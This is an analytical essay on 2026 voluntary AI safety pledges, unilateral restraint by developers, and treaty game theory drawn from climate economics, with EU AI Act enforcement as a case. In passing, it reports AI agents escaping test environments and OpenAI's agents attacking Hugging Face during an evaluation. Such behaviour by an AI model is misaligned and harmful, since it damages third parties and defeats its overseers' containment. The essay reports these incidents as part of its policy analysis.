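CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the controls as voluntary in its headline, and the summary beneath refers to the leaders of "the country's largest artificial intelligence companies". Neither mentions that Microsoft and every Chinese developer are missing from the agreement. Microsoft had representatives at the White House meeting, so someone who knew who attended could easily assume that it had signed. Zuckerberg wrote of "every major American lab", which is defensible if Microsoft doesn't count as one, but leaves out the rest of the world.

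Macron's post about the Paris Call was more misleading. "We secured commitments from everyone on three priorities", he wrote, in the translation in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The meeting he described had about 50 participants, including the US Treasury Secretary, whose government did not sign. Macron may have meant spoken commitments, but someone who read only the post would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had declined.

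Suppose signatories account for 60 per cent of the danger, and an agreement halves the danger they pose without changing the danger from anyone else. The total danger falls by 30 per cent, but a reader who thinks every developer signed will believe it fell by 50 per cent, even if they judge the effect on each signatory correctly. This mistake is easier to make when the signatories are famous, because readers can notice who is absent only if they know which other companies and states could cause the harm.

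Even people who notice that a party is missing from an agreement may mistake its absence for carelessness. The United States and Britain seemed to have opposite reasons for rejecting the 2025 Paris summit statement. Vice President JD Vance complained about excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to Olson in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*.

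The Press Herald writer also warned that missing members give signatories an excuse. China was not among the countries the White House consulted in 2023, and the writer expected American companies to cite Chinese competition when they wanted to disregard their commitments. If so, even the companies that sign a partial agreement are less likely to keep it than they would be to keep a complete one, and the public is unlikely to take that into account.

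### Whether a pledge can raise the alarm instead

Defenders of these agreements can reply that critics publicise every gap. A pledge gives journalists a news event, a text to examine and a list of signatories to check for omissions, so it may alert the public instead of reassuring it.

Coverage of the autumn agreements gives this reply some support, because several articles gave readers little reason to feel reassured. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) told French readers which major powers, including France, had not signed the Call for Control. Stanciuc named the main absentees from the Paris Call, and her article's headline included CeSIA's verdict that the call lacked teeth. Nautilus reported that the Accord had "inspired mockery" from AI experts.

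The critics' warnings may undercut their own argument, because the better they persuade people that a pledge is worthless, the less likely it is to deceive anyone. They can answer that the public stays alert only because they keep warning it, and that many people never hear the warning. Someone who read only The Western Journal's opening line or Macron's post would have formed a very different impression from a reader of Nautilus. Whether pledges calm or alarm people on balance depends on how many see each kind of coverage and what they remember of it.

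People can also discount a pledge too heavily. The blogger Zvi, in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, called the Accord "nonzero Actual Progress rather than a step backwards". If he is right, someone who dismisses it entirely also misjudges the danger, though that error is less likely to make them complacent.

Heavily discounting companies' pledges is also bad for safety. The reader who commented on the Center for AI Safety's article complained that companies have little reason to make commitments if critics then tell them the commitments meant nothing. A public that ignores all signatures avoids false assurance, but it also gives a careful company no credit for signing a demanding pledge. Khanna's proposal would ease this problem, because a federal agency that received the auditors' reports could distinguish careful signatories from careless ones.

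## The case that restraint by some developers helps the less careful

Some people worry more about sincere pledges than empty ones, because if a careful developer slows down and its rivals don't, a rival may build the most powerful systems first, with weaker safeguards. The careful developer's restraint would then have made the world more dangerous. Two leading developers have allowed for this possibility in their safety frameworks.

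### How Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rivals into their rules

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, until Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

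In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which no single developer can produce the safe outcome alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

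The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, for now one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
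- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument themselves. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The argument is about a close race against a careless rival, and neither situation is one. In such a race, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything, but the company would have to explain itself. If it justified going ahead partly by the risks that other developers impose anyway, it would have to publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it had done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning played a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve.

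OpenAI had made a similar allowance in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes it as a statement that OpenAI might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. It doesn't require OpenAI to do so. The allowance concerns the safeguards on a model, whereas Anthropic's appendix mostly concerns whether to delay a model.

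According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 saying that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

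### The same argument between states

American officials make this argument about China. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

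Anthropic also makes this case. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Congress in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably be imbued with authoritarianism, and that America must take "decisive action" to prevail (Clark, 2025). In an essay about who might lead in AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

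Clark and Trump agree that America should win, but they disagree about the danger. Clark told Congress that the country also had to deal with the technology's risks. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". The blogger Decker (2026) takes a position between theirs in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He accepts that AI could eventually cause a catastrophe but sees no realistic path to human extinction for at least three years. He warns that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

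This difference matters when someone proposes that everybody slow down together. A person who thinks the danger is serious, and objects only to slowing down alone, should welcome the proposal. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for a mutual pause when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate one if every other company and country paused too. He answered "I think so", according to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*. A person who thinks the danger is small has little reason to accept even a mutual pause, since it would delay the benefits of AI for everyone. Debaters often blur the two positions. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a verified pause by both America and China, and the opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone.

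In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Only the first reason is about rivals, which makes his position harder to classify. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

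### When slowing down backfires

A developer that slows down reduces the risk from its own work but makes it more likely that a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful developer stays in front at full speed, 6 per cent if it stays in front while going slowly, and 20 per cent if a careless rival overtakes it. Slowing down is then safer as long as it adds less than about a 29 per cent chance of being overtaken. If the rival is nearly as careful, and the chance of catastrophe with it in front is 12 per cent, the limit rises to about 67 per cent. The argument against restraint therefore needs a rival that is both much less careful and close behind.

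The restrained developer may not be the more careful one. Every company has a motive to think it is more careful than its rivals, and companies usually make the comparison themselves. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argued that a well-meaning plan for the good companies to stay ahead is basically the same as an openly jingoistic plan for America to dominate, because both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

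The record also gives some reason for doubt, because a developer may well be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough for its lead to reassure anyone. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI took the expensive precaution of interrupting a large training run in 2026 to improve its safety. But according to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

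It is much more plausible that one American company would overtake another that held back than that China would overtake America. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI could pass it quickly. If all the American developers slowed down, a Chinese developer would have to make up a larger gap, with fewer chips. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

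Catching up is also easier than overtaking. A follower that learns from American models may slow down when those models stop improving. mtslive, in *America First*, therefore suggests that coordination between American developers might be enough to slow the frontier without losing their lead, but admits this is speculation without much evidence. The size of that lead limits how long American developers can slow down and still stay ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary.

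Amodei says a leading developer can push others to build more safely, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that a company has more influence when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Leading therefore has its own downside for safety, which people who argue against restraint tend to leave out.

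Amodei's account comes from Anthropic itself, and Zvi worries that candidates may name whichever practice they think the company wants to hear about. OpenAI has publicly imitated Anthropic at least once. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same soon afterwards. But OpenAI was copying a precaution, and it might have done so even if Anthropic had been slightly behind. Amodei says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front.

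One developer's influence can also lower others' standards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still considers honesty about a company's constraints better than maintaining a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

### If every promise depends on the weakest rival

The most troubling objection is that any company can use this reasoning, and if they all do, none of their promises is binding. One careless developer could free OpenAI and Anthropic from promises they might otherwise have kept. If it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may then relax its own requirements. Anthropic no longer has strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so it isn't obliged to match the careful ones. If it has no significant lead either, the appendix doesn't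 require it to delay.

A rival that is careful but secretive has much the same effect as a careless one, because Anthropic's second condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Conditional promises can also spread caution. If every developer could see that its rivals had good safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them, and no company would lose its lead by being careful. Conditional promises can therefore leave developers generally careful or generally careless, and the outcome may depend on whether outsiders can verify the safeguards. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it means the promises are worth little until that verification exists.

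Some critics would pause first rather than wait for others to do so. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. This limits how much of its lead the company can lose. Irving also doubts that companies would keep a promise to pause once others do, because they would have to judge ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions. Lifland proposes a similar approach for the United States, which would pause, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China insisted on racing.

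Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised campaigners for telling companies to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", or SURA. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that much of the remaining hope then rests on companies that take the danger seriously, and that stopping alone would give up that hope. Irving replied that this argument fails against a pause with a planned way to resume. It works better against a company that would stop permanently whatever its rivals did.

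Others think calculating the consequences is the wrong approach. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argued that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it. Someone who accepts that principle will not change their mind because of evidence about rivals.

### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a middle course between stopping alone and racing ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He divided his plan by how many parties each step needs:

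1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, including a waiver from antitrust law.
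3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The order answers part of the weakest-rival objection. Evaluators inside each company could provide the evidence that conditional promises depend on, so a developer would no longer have to guess whether its competitors had slowed down.

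The third step is in tension with the rest of Amodei's policy. He wants China's cooperation, but he also wants tighter controls on the chips it can buy, partly so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chip controls may make a slowdown by democracies safer but could also make an agreement with China harder to reach.

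On 30 November Amodei went slightly further, saying that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to make everyone wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström harshly criticized the 14-day wait, calculating that even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, the waits would delay this by only 84 days in total.

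### Which measures cost a developer its lead

The argument against restraint applies only to measures that slow a developer down, and several of the measures under discussion barely do. The table's delays for the two waiting periods are Lifland's median estimates of how much later AI would fully automate AI research. They come from a model with wide uncertainty and depend on the waits continuing throughout the period of rapid progress.

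| Measure | Cost in speed | Terms on which developers accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Little, apart from staff time | Anthropic committed alone; OpenAI followed |
| Published risk reports | Little, apart from staff time | Anthropic publishes them whatever its rivals do |
| Security against theft of models | Some effort, but it also protects the lead | Anthropic promises some measures alone, but not the full standard it recommends for the industry |
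| Holding back a finished model while research continues | Little at first, though the company loses sales | Elon Musk of xAI suggested that companies could do this |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | About two weeks | Anthropic adopted it alone, as an experiment |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About two months | Amodei wants the law to impose it on everyone |
| Stopping research on new capabilities | Possibly the whole lead | Amodei rejects it |

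A measure can sound drastic and still barely slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Lifland estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off those capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A company could hardly claim that so short a delay would give a careless rival a decisive lead, but the delay would also do little to reduce the danger.

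Measures that are easy to adopt can become burdensome once they have consequences. Evaluators who only report what they find barely delay a developer, but they might delay it by months if they could hold back a model until they were satisfied. Holding back a finished model also does the developer more harm the longer it lasts because, as Rodriguez points out, rivals use the time to win customers, investors and researchers.

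Besides competition over speed, concern about intellectual property makes developers reluctant. Zvi reported in December that the companies had let evaluators in but, for this reason, were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised.

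## The case for binding or penalising those who stay out

If careful developers lose ground by holding back, one answer is to stop their rivals from gaining by it. Supporters want governments to bind outsiders by law, penalise them for staying out, or delay everyone's duties until enough actors have joined. They doubt that goodwill can sustain a partial agreement, because outsiders can benefit from others' restraint without limiting themselves.

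Most of the theory comes from climate economics. William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, wrote in *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) that the main climate treaties relied on "voluntary arrangements, which induce free-riding that undermines any agreement". AI safety has a similar free-rider problem, because a careful developer bears the whole cost of its tests but shares the benefit with its rivals.

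### Why voluntary groups stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied agreements that no third party can enforce, so countries stay in only if they are better off than they would be if they left. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little to improve on what happens without them.

In the simplest version of the argument, N equal actors each choose an amount of safety effort, q. Every unit of effort, whoever makes it, is worth b to each actor. An actor's own effort costs it c·q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

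An outsider gains b from each unit of effort, and the next unit costs cq when its effort is q. It adds effort until cq = b, so it stops at q = b/c. Each member of a group of k actors also counts the benefit to the other members, so it adds effort until cq = kb and stops at q = kb/c.

Now suppose one of the k members leaves. It cuts its own effort to b/c, which saves it (b²/2c)(k² − 1). But total effort falls by 2(k − 1)b/c. Half of that fall is the leaver's own cut. The other half comes from the remaining members, who each do b/c less because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. The fall in total effort costs the leaver 2(k − 1)b²/c. It stays only if this loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to:

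k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0

The left side equals (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only when k is from one to three. The largest stable group therefore has three members, however many actors there are, and the third member is indifferent between staying and leaving.

The table shows this for ten actors when b and c both equal one. An actor's payoff is its benefit from everyone's effort minus the cost of its own.

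| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

All ten actors would be much better off in a full agreement than in none, but each would do better still by staying out while the other nine cooperate. The stable group of three adds only 6 of the 90 extra units of effort that full cooperation would bring.

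Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reached much the same result. In his simple model, stable groups have two or three countries, however much damage emissions do. Ten identical countries would form five separate pairs, and the average price they put on carbon would be a fifth of the efficient level. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, extended the model to many periods and found that stable groups still had at most three members, even with very patient governments, if the agreement covered everything that mattered.

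### What the result depends on

The limit of three matters less if there are few capable actors. Almost 200 countries emit carbon dioxide, but most frontier AI developers are based in the United States or China. If the actors are the US and Chinese governments, the model predicts that an agreement between them could be stable. It predicts that a voluntary pledge among ten companies is less likely to hold.

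But the model leaves out rivalry. In it, an actor that leaves the group avoids its own effort and gains nothing else from the others' restraint. An AI developer that stays out may also win customers and take the lead, which makes leaving more attractive and could break up even a group of two.

The result also depends on members choosing the effort that is best for the whole group. If they agree to do only half as much, each member's effort is kb/2c. In the ten-actor example, six members then stay, and total effort rises to 22, compared with 16 for the more ambitious group of three. This gives some support to people who want modest terms that many actors can accept.

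Other assumptions can greatly change the number of countries able to cooperate. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that even three countries would be too many to cooperate on some problems, while as many as 200 could cooperate on others. Real environmental agreements have 25 members on average, according to Harstad. Nordhaus explains results like this by saying that agreements tend to be either small or shallow, so an agreement with many members may require little of them.

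Harstad found another way to keep a large group together, in a treaty that limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If a country drops out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest less under a short agreement, because they expect that anyone with good technology will have to do more in the next round. The extra pollution that results also harms the country that left, which gives countries a reason to stay. This can keep every country in, but only if governments are patient enough, clean technology is neither too cheap nor too expensive, and members are free to choose how long the agreement lasts.

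### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A shared fear of disaster might make penalties unnecessary. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. The researchers didn't tell them the game was about climate change.

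Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but neither was binding.

In the other versions, the loss was uncertain (between €10 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were. After everyone had bought their chips, a volunteer started a computerised spinning wheel to set the uncertain numbers.

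| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each. The tenth player can spend €6 on the last 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, who may have to pay €1 for it.

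Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. Players with an uncertain threshold also proposed higher targets, so the least successful groups would have seemed the most ambitious from their proposals alone.

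AI looks more like the versions of the experiment that failed. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, and no company can be sure that disaster begins at the thresholds in its safety framework. There is also no agreed range for the danger point, like the students' range of 100 to 200 chips.

Better measurement might therefore help developers cooperate as well as build safer models, and it may not need to be perfect. Barrett and Dannenberg explain in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) that, in theory, groups should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail only when it is large. Laboratory evidence reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also suggests that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold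 than when they face none. If the threshold is clear and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost, no outside penalty may be needed. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

Students playing for a few euros are a limited guide to how governments and AI companies will behave. No player could gain by overtaking the others, for example. Players could also make up for someone who bought too few chips by buying more themselves, but extra testing at Anthropic can't make up for a dangerous model released by somebody else. Even in the game, one player was sometimes enough to ruin the result. In both groups that failed when they knew the threshold and the loss, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

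### Duties that begin once enough have joined

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement binds no one until a set number of actors have joined. This gives each member a reason to stay, since one departure could end the agreement.

Suppose the ten actors in the earlier example agree that their duties will begin only if eight join. With exactly eight members, total effort is 66, about four times what the voluntary group of three achieves. Each member's payoff is 34. If one leaves, the agreement lapses and that member's payoff falls to 9.5, so all eight stay.

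The clause doesn't attract the last two actors. An outsider's payoff is 65.5 when there are eight members, so everyone would rather be one of the two outsiders. All the actors might stay out, each hoping that others will fill the eight places.

Setting the minimum number of members below full membership does at least make it harder for one actor to block the agreement. If ten actors each have an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting, requiring only eight instead of all ten raises the chance of an agreement from about 11 per cent to about 68 per cent.

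Such a clause is weak because members may not want to carry out the threat. If one of the eight left, the remaining seven would each get 27.5 by carrying on together and only 9.5 by giving up. If they carried on, the leaver would get 51.5, more than it got as a member. An actor that expects the others to carry on can therefore ignore the clause.

Some AI developers already make promises of this kind. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors and Demis Hassabis's tentative support for a mutual pause both amount to doing only as much as the least careful developer does, so a single rival can prevent either from taking effect.

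An agreement with a lower participation threshold would be harder to block, but the threshold would have to be based on which capable actors join rather than on the number of signatures. It could be set as a share of the computing power used to train frontier models, much as the Kyoto Protocol required a share of emissions as well as a number of countries before it took effect.

A minimum-participation clause also has the drawback of letting signatories do nothing until enough others join. Developers could avoid this by adopting easy measures immediately and attaching the condition only to those that would make them lose their lead.

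### A tariff on outsiders

Nordhaus's remedy is a climate club whose members would keep their domestic carbon prices above an agreed minimum and charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff would apply even to goods made cleanly, because its aim is to persuade countries to join.

He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club that already includes every other rich country. The club's minimum carbon price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. The table shows the yearly gain or loss to the United States.

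| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion |
| 4 per cent tariff on outsiders | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

Joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion worse off than staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if there is one. Part of the difference comes from members' gains on the tariffs they charge. Most sanctions, by contrast, also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes threats to use them less believable.

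Nordhaus tried 44 combinations of tariff and carbon price in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. No region joined when the tariff was zero. Tariffs of 3 per cent or more achieved all the possible gains from cooperation at a carbon price of $25, and a 5 per cent tariff achieved almost all of them at $50.

The club did much worse when it required a higher carbon price. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff didn't bring every country in. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower than when the club required $50, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. Similarly, a penalty that persuades a government to accept outside evaluators in its laboratories might not persuade it to stop research on new capabilities.

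The more serious difficulty is that Nordhaus assumes outsiders don't retaliate. He proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) agrees that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that potent trade restrictions "may lack credibility and legitimacy".

Penalising those who stay out is particularly difficult in AI because they are so powerful. A tariff club built on the Call for Control or the Paris Call would need countries such as Finland, Norway and Canada to penalise American and Chinese goods, and both governments could retaliate much harder. A club led by the United States would have more power over others, but the American government would first have to want one.

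Access to something valuable can also persuade actors to join. Barrett and Dannenberg point to trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and to technical standards for oil tankers, which became more useful to each country as more countries adopted them. A shared AI safety test might work similarly if customers, insurers and regulators in many countries accepted the same result. Developers would then have a commercial reason to pass it, even if no one threatened a tariff.

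### Market access and the EU AI Act

A government can also require safety measures from anyone who sells in its market, even if the seller hasn't signed an agreement and its home government hasn't consented.

The EU AI Act is the main working example, since it binds even companies such as Meta that refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice. Signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but it does not exempt the company from the law, as the Arabic news site Arab 48 explains.

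The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The EU's July 2026 amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that could cause the most widespread harm must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Publishing a model's weights under an open licence doesn't remove these extra duties.

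Enforcement of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

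The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, who had to explain their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other, of more than 30 requests, went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

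Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48, so the Act has reached some developers that never signed the Code. It is less clear that the Act has made them safer. Arab 48 reports that the 30 or more companies answered questions about safety and security, but according to Mondaq's more detailed account, the questions were about copyright and training data. If Mondaq is right, the EU's widest action so far had little to do with catastrophic risk.

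On 6 November the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the Commission could open investigations.

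Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the affair as a first test of the rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, so the affair can't show whether the EU will be equally firm with a company that refused to sign. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a frontier developer or removed its model from the market. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaigners were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in late November.

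The EU is willing to close its market to some AI products. On 2 December it began banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Shutting out a frontier model that many European businesses use would be much harder, because the banned systems do obvious harm and have few defenders.

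Market-access rules also miss whatever a developer keeps out of the market. Nordhaus makes a similar point about taxing imports for the carbon emitted in making them. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a tax would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A laboratory that uses a dangerous model only for its own research, and sells nothing in Europe, has little reason to fear the Commission. A model can do harm before it goes on sale, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

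AI is in one respect easier to regulate through trade than electricity is, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. Tests carried out to meet EU rules can therefore also protect users in Texas. The developer could still release the model elsewhere first, or sell Europeans a separate version.

### Proposals made for AI

For companies under the same government, a law is a simpler remedy than a club. Congress could require every American developer to follow the same rule, so that none could gain by staying out. Dario Amodei's proposal to legally require developers to wait before using a new model for research would work this way. Developers in other countries are a harder problem.

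Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation set minimum safety standards and certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Certified countries would ban imports of AI-dependent goods from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them the chips needed to develop AI.

A trade ban would reach further than the EU Act. If a government let one reckless laboratory operate, the country's exporters could lose their foreign markets even if the laboratory sold nothing abroad. Those exporters would have a reason to demand stricter rules at home. But as more businesses use AI, it would become difficult to tell which goods depend on it. A ban that covered nearly all trade would be a powerful threat, but few governments would want to carry it out.

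In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, published a stricter draft treaty. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI and bans research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The draft also provides for action against countries outside the coalition that threaten the ban, and does not rule out force. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

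MIRI's proposal is extreme partly because it accounts for how much a state might expect to gain by winning the AI race. Nordhaus's tariffs work when a country gains a few billion dollars a year by staying out. A government that thinks everything depends on winning the AI race won't give it up to avoid a 4 per cent tariff. The penalty would have to be enormous, or the government would have to believe that winning could destroy it too.

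Severe penalties could also divide the world into hostile blocs. A country that can't buy advanced chips has a strong reason to make its own, and once it succeeds, threatening to withhold them no longer works. It might set up a rival group with weaker standards. Even sincere safety rules could look like an attempt to hold competitors back, as Amodei's plan did to the Global Times.

Supporters of a club can reply that its penalties end when a country joins. In Nordhaus's model, nobody pays the tariff once everyone is a member. But a Chinese developer can't escape American chip controls by adopting better safety measures, so the controls' failure to win China's cooperation is weak evidence that a club would fail.

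But the reply works only if the club would really let China in. American politicians would have to accept that a certified China could buy the best chips and compete on equal terms. Otherwise, China would have little to gain by complying.

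## How much risk is left when some actors do not sign

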